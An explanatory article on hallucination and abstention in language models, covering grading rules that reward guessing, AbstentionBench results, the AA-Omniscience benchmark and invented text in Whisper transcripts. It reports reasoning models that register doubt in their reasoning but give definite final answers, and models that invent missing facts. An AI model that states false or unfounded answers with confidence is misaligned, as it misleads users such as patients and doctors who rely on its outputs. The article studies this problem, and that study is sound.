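Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, discourage models from declining to answer. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so a model gets the highest expected score by never declining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't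 know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained invented facts.

Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper shows how much the grading matters for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The last two columns subtract a penalty for each wrong answer:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |
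| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |

Measured by accuracy alone, o4-mini is better, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers.

The remedy in the 2025 paper is to choose a confidence level t and put the grading rule in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

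p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so a model gains by answering only when its confidence exceeds t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and 9 at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. Answering only when p > t is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1 − t.

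If the prompt states the penalty for wrong answers, the same model can guess in an exam and be more cautious elsewhere. When told that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini declined just 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only 5.8 points. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so declining those questions was reasonable when the prompt didn't call for guessing.

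### Does changing the grading work?

The four larger models also declined more often as the stated penalty rose. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5 averaged 0.18 points per question when it was told the rule and 0.05 when it was not. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative scores, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence level when they ask a question. A model could learn to follow the rule in tests but keep guessing in ordinary conversations. The three categories are also crude. "Sometime in autumn" is a useful answer to a question about someone's birthday, and a long biography with one wrong date is better than an entirely invented one.

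It is also hard to show how much of the guessing comes from the grading. The survey of benchmarks shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but it doesn't prove that this incentive causes the guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. More direct evidence comes from training, where the grading rule changes the model itself. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the Tülu 3 versions and found that the model declined less often when it should have after the last stage of training, which rewarded it for answers that a program could check, mostly in math.

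Developers can include a penalty for wrong answers in this kind of training, but a fixed penalty gives the model a fixed tolerance for risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore trains models to adjust to a confidence level stated in the question. It notes that an earlier method with the same aim failed to make models behave differently at different levels, so stating the level is evidently not enough unless training teaches the model to use it.

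*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a small model, with 4 billion parameters, learned to judge its confidence about as well as leading models. Among several leading models, the more accurate ones did not tend to hallucinate less, so developers can't assume that a more knowledgeable model will be better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

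### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

AbstentionBench tests this skill on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 data sets, mixed with questions that do have answers. Kirichenko and colleagues sort the reasons for declining into six groups:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
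- The background information leaves out something essential.
- The question doesn't make clear what the person wants.

Three of the data sets were made by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary math and science problems. A problem about someone who buys several boxes of eggs might be reduced to "How many eggs does she have?"

The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined to answer. Another language model classified each reply as a rejection or not, counting both "I don't know" and replies that pointed out what was missing as rejections. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, which is good enough to detect large differences between models but not small ones.

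Kirichenko and colleagues tested how well 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, decline to answer. Scores ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical set. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but no model was best on every set. Size made almost no difference, since Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well.

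In two cases where developers had built a reasoning model from an ordinary one, training for reasoning reduced the rate of correct rejections by 24% on average. The drop also appeared in math and science, the subjects that this training concentrates on. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and then solved the resulting problem.

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how much one of these models could write before answering, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its rate of correct rejections stayed about the same on one set of math problems and fell on another. The results for o1 were mixed, so the effect may depend on how developers train a model.

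The models often detected the problem. Their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem can't be solved, but their answers don't state this. This fits the explanation based on rewards, because training that rewards only final answers doesn't encourage a model to express doubt.

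An instruction describing when to decline made both kinds of model decline more often, with few additional unnecessary rejections. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness, but it is an easy improvement for anyone who uses a model. All the models they tested are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### How the newest models do

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a more recent benchmark designed at the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers the score. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5.

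When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). By spring 2026, the top score was 33. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and 79% correct answers.

These two figures imply that Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of the questions wrong and declines or only partly answers about 9%. So when it doesn't give a right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Most of its lead comes from how much it knows.

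Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong + partial + declined)

This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't give the right one. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4%. Its net score is no higher than 64, the score of the third-placed entry, so it must answer fewer than about 66% of the questions correctly. It gets fewer right than Claude Fable 5.2, either because it has learned less or because it declines more questions it could answer, but it makes far fewer mistakes.

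Whether Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Argon is better depends on how serious a mistake is. With a penalty of 3 points per mistake instead of 1, Claude Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 43, and Gemini 4 Argon would be ahead if it gets at least half the questions right. This assumes that neither model would change its behavior if the prompt stated the penalty.

The hallucination rate is of little use on its own, because a model that declined every question would score zero. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for a model with about a billion parameters, which is far too small to answer many of the questions correctly.

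Developers' own figures need similar care. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its published hallucination rate for Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. The previous model's rate fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of performance. The new model had the lower rate both times, but the size of its advantage depended on details of the test.

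AA-Omniscience measures knowledge of facts, so a good score doesn't show how a model handles a meaningless or garbled question. Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper gives an example closer to that case. In November 2025, they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One right answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

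A language model that has never seen a rare abbreviation can't distinguish it from a random string. It would be a mistake either to invent a meaning or to call the letters meaningless. The model could instead say that it doesn't recognize the letters and ask where the person found them. Similarly, if it can work out most of a question full of typing errors, it can ask about the rest instead of guessing or dismissing the whole question as gibberish.

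### Speech that a transcriber cannot make out

Speech recognition offers clear examples of input that a system can't interpret, such as silence, background noise and words that even a human listener can't make out. Many modern transcribers work like a language model that also receives sound. They choose each token based partly on the audio and partly on what would normally come next in a text. When the audio gives little information, they can rely mostly on the likely text and produce a fluent sentence that nobody said.

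Allison Koenecke and colleagues studied invented text in transcripts from the 2023 version of Whisper, OpenAI's transcriber, in *Careless Whisper* (2024). About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the recording. Of these invented passages, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or made false statements about people. If each recording lasts ten seconds, a rate of 1% means three or four invented passages per hour of speech.

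The errors were more common for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Koenecke and colleagues found that invented text was more likely in recordings with longer stretches without speech, and people with aphasia often pause for longer. A transcriber can therefore be very accurate on average and still put false statements into the records of the patients who find them hardest to correct.

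Whisper has a kind of reject category, a special token that means "no speech". It calculates this token's probability at the start of each stretch of audio. By default, OpenAI's published code skips the stretch only if this probability is above 60% and the text Whisper would otherwise write has an average probability below about 37% per token. If a recording is silent and the "no speech" probability is 90%, but Whisper also produces a common phrase such as "Thank you for watching" with an average probability of 50% per token, the code keeps the phrase. The second condition protects real speech from deletion, but it also lets through the invented text that sounds most natural.

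Developers can put a speech detector in front of the transcriber to filter out silence. This doesn't help with unclear speech, and a detector that is too strict will also remove quiet or slurred speech.

An explicit "unintelligible" mark handles unclear speech better than either guessing or deleting it. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 short statements from patients, and the transcriber can't make out 40 of them. This is what the record would contain with each approach:

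| What the system does | What the doctor reads | Can someone recover the words? |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 40 passages that may be false, with no warning | Only by checking all 1,000 recordings |
| Deletes them | Nothing, as if the patient had been silent | Only by checking all 1,000 recordings |
| Marks them with the time | 40 visible gaps | Yes, by listening to 40 recordings |

As with other rejected inputs, the mark helps only if the hospital keeps the audio and someone follows up. A nurse who knows the patient may understand words that the transcriber could not, or can ask the patient to repeat them.
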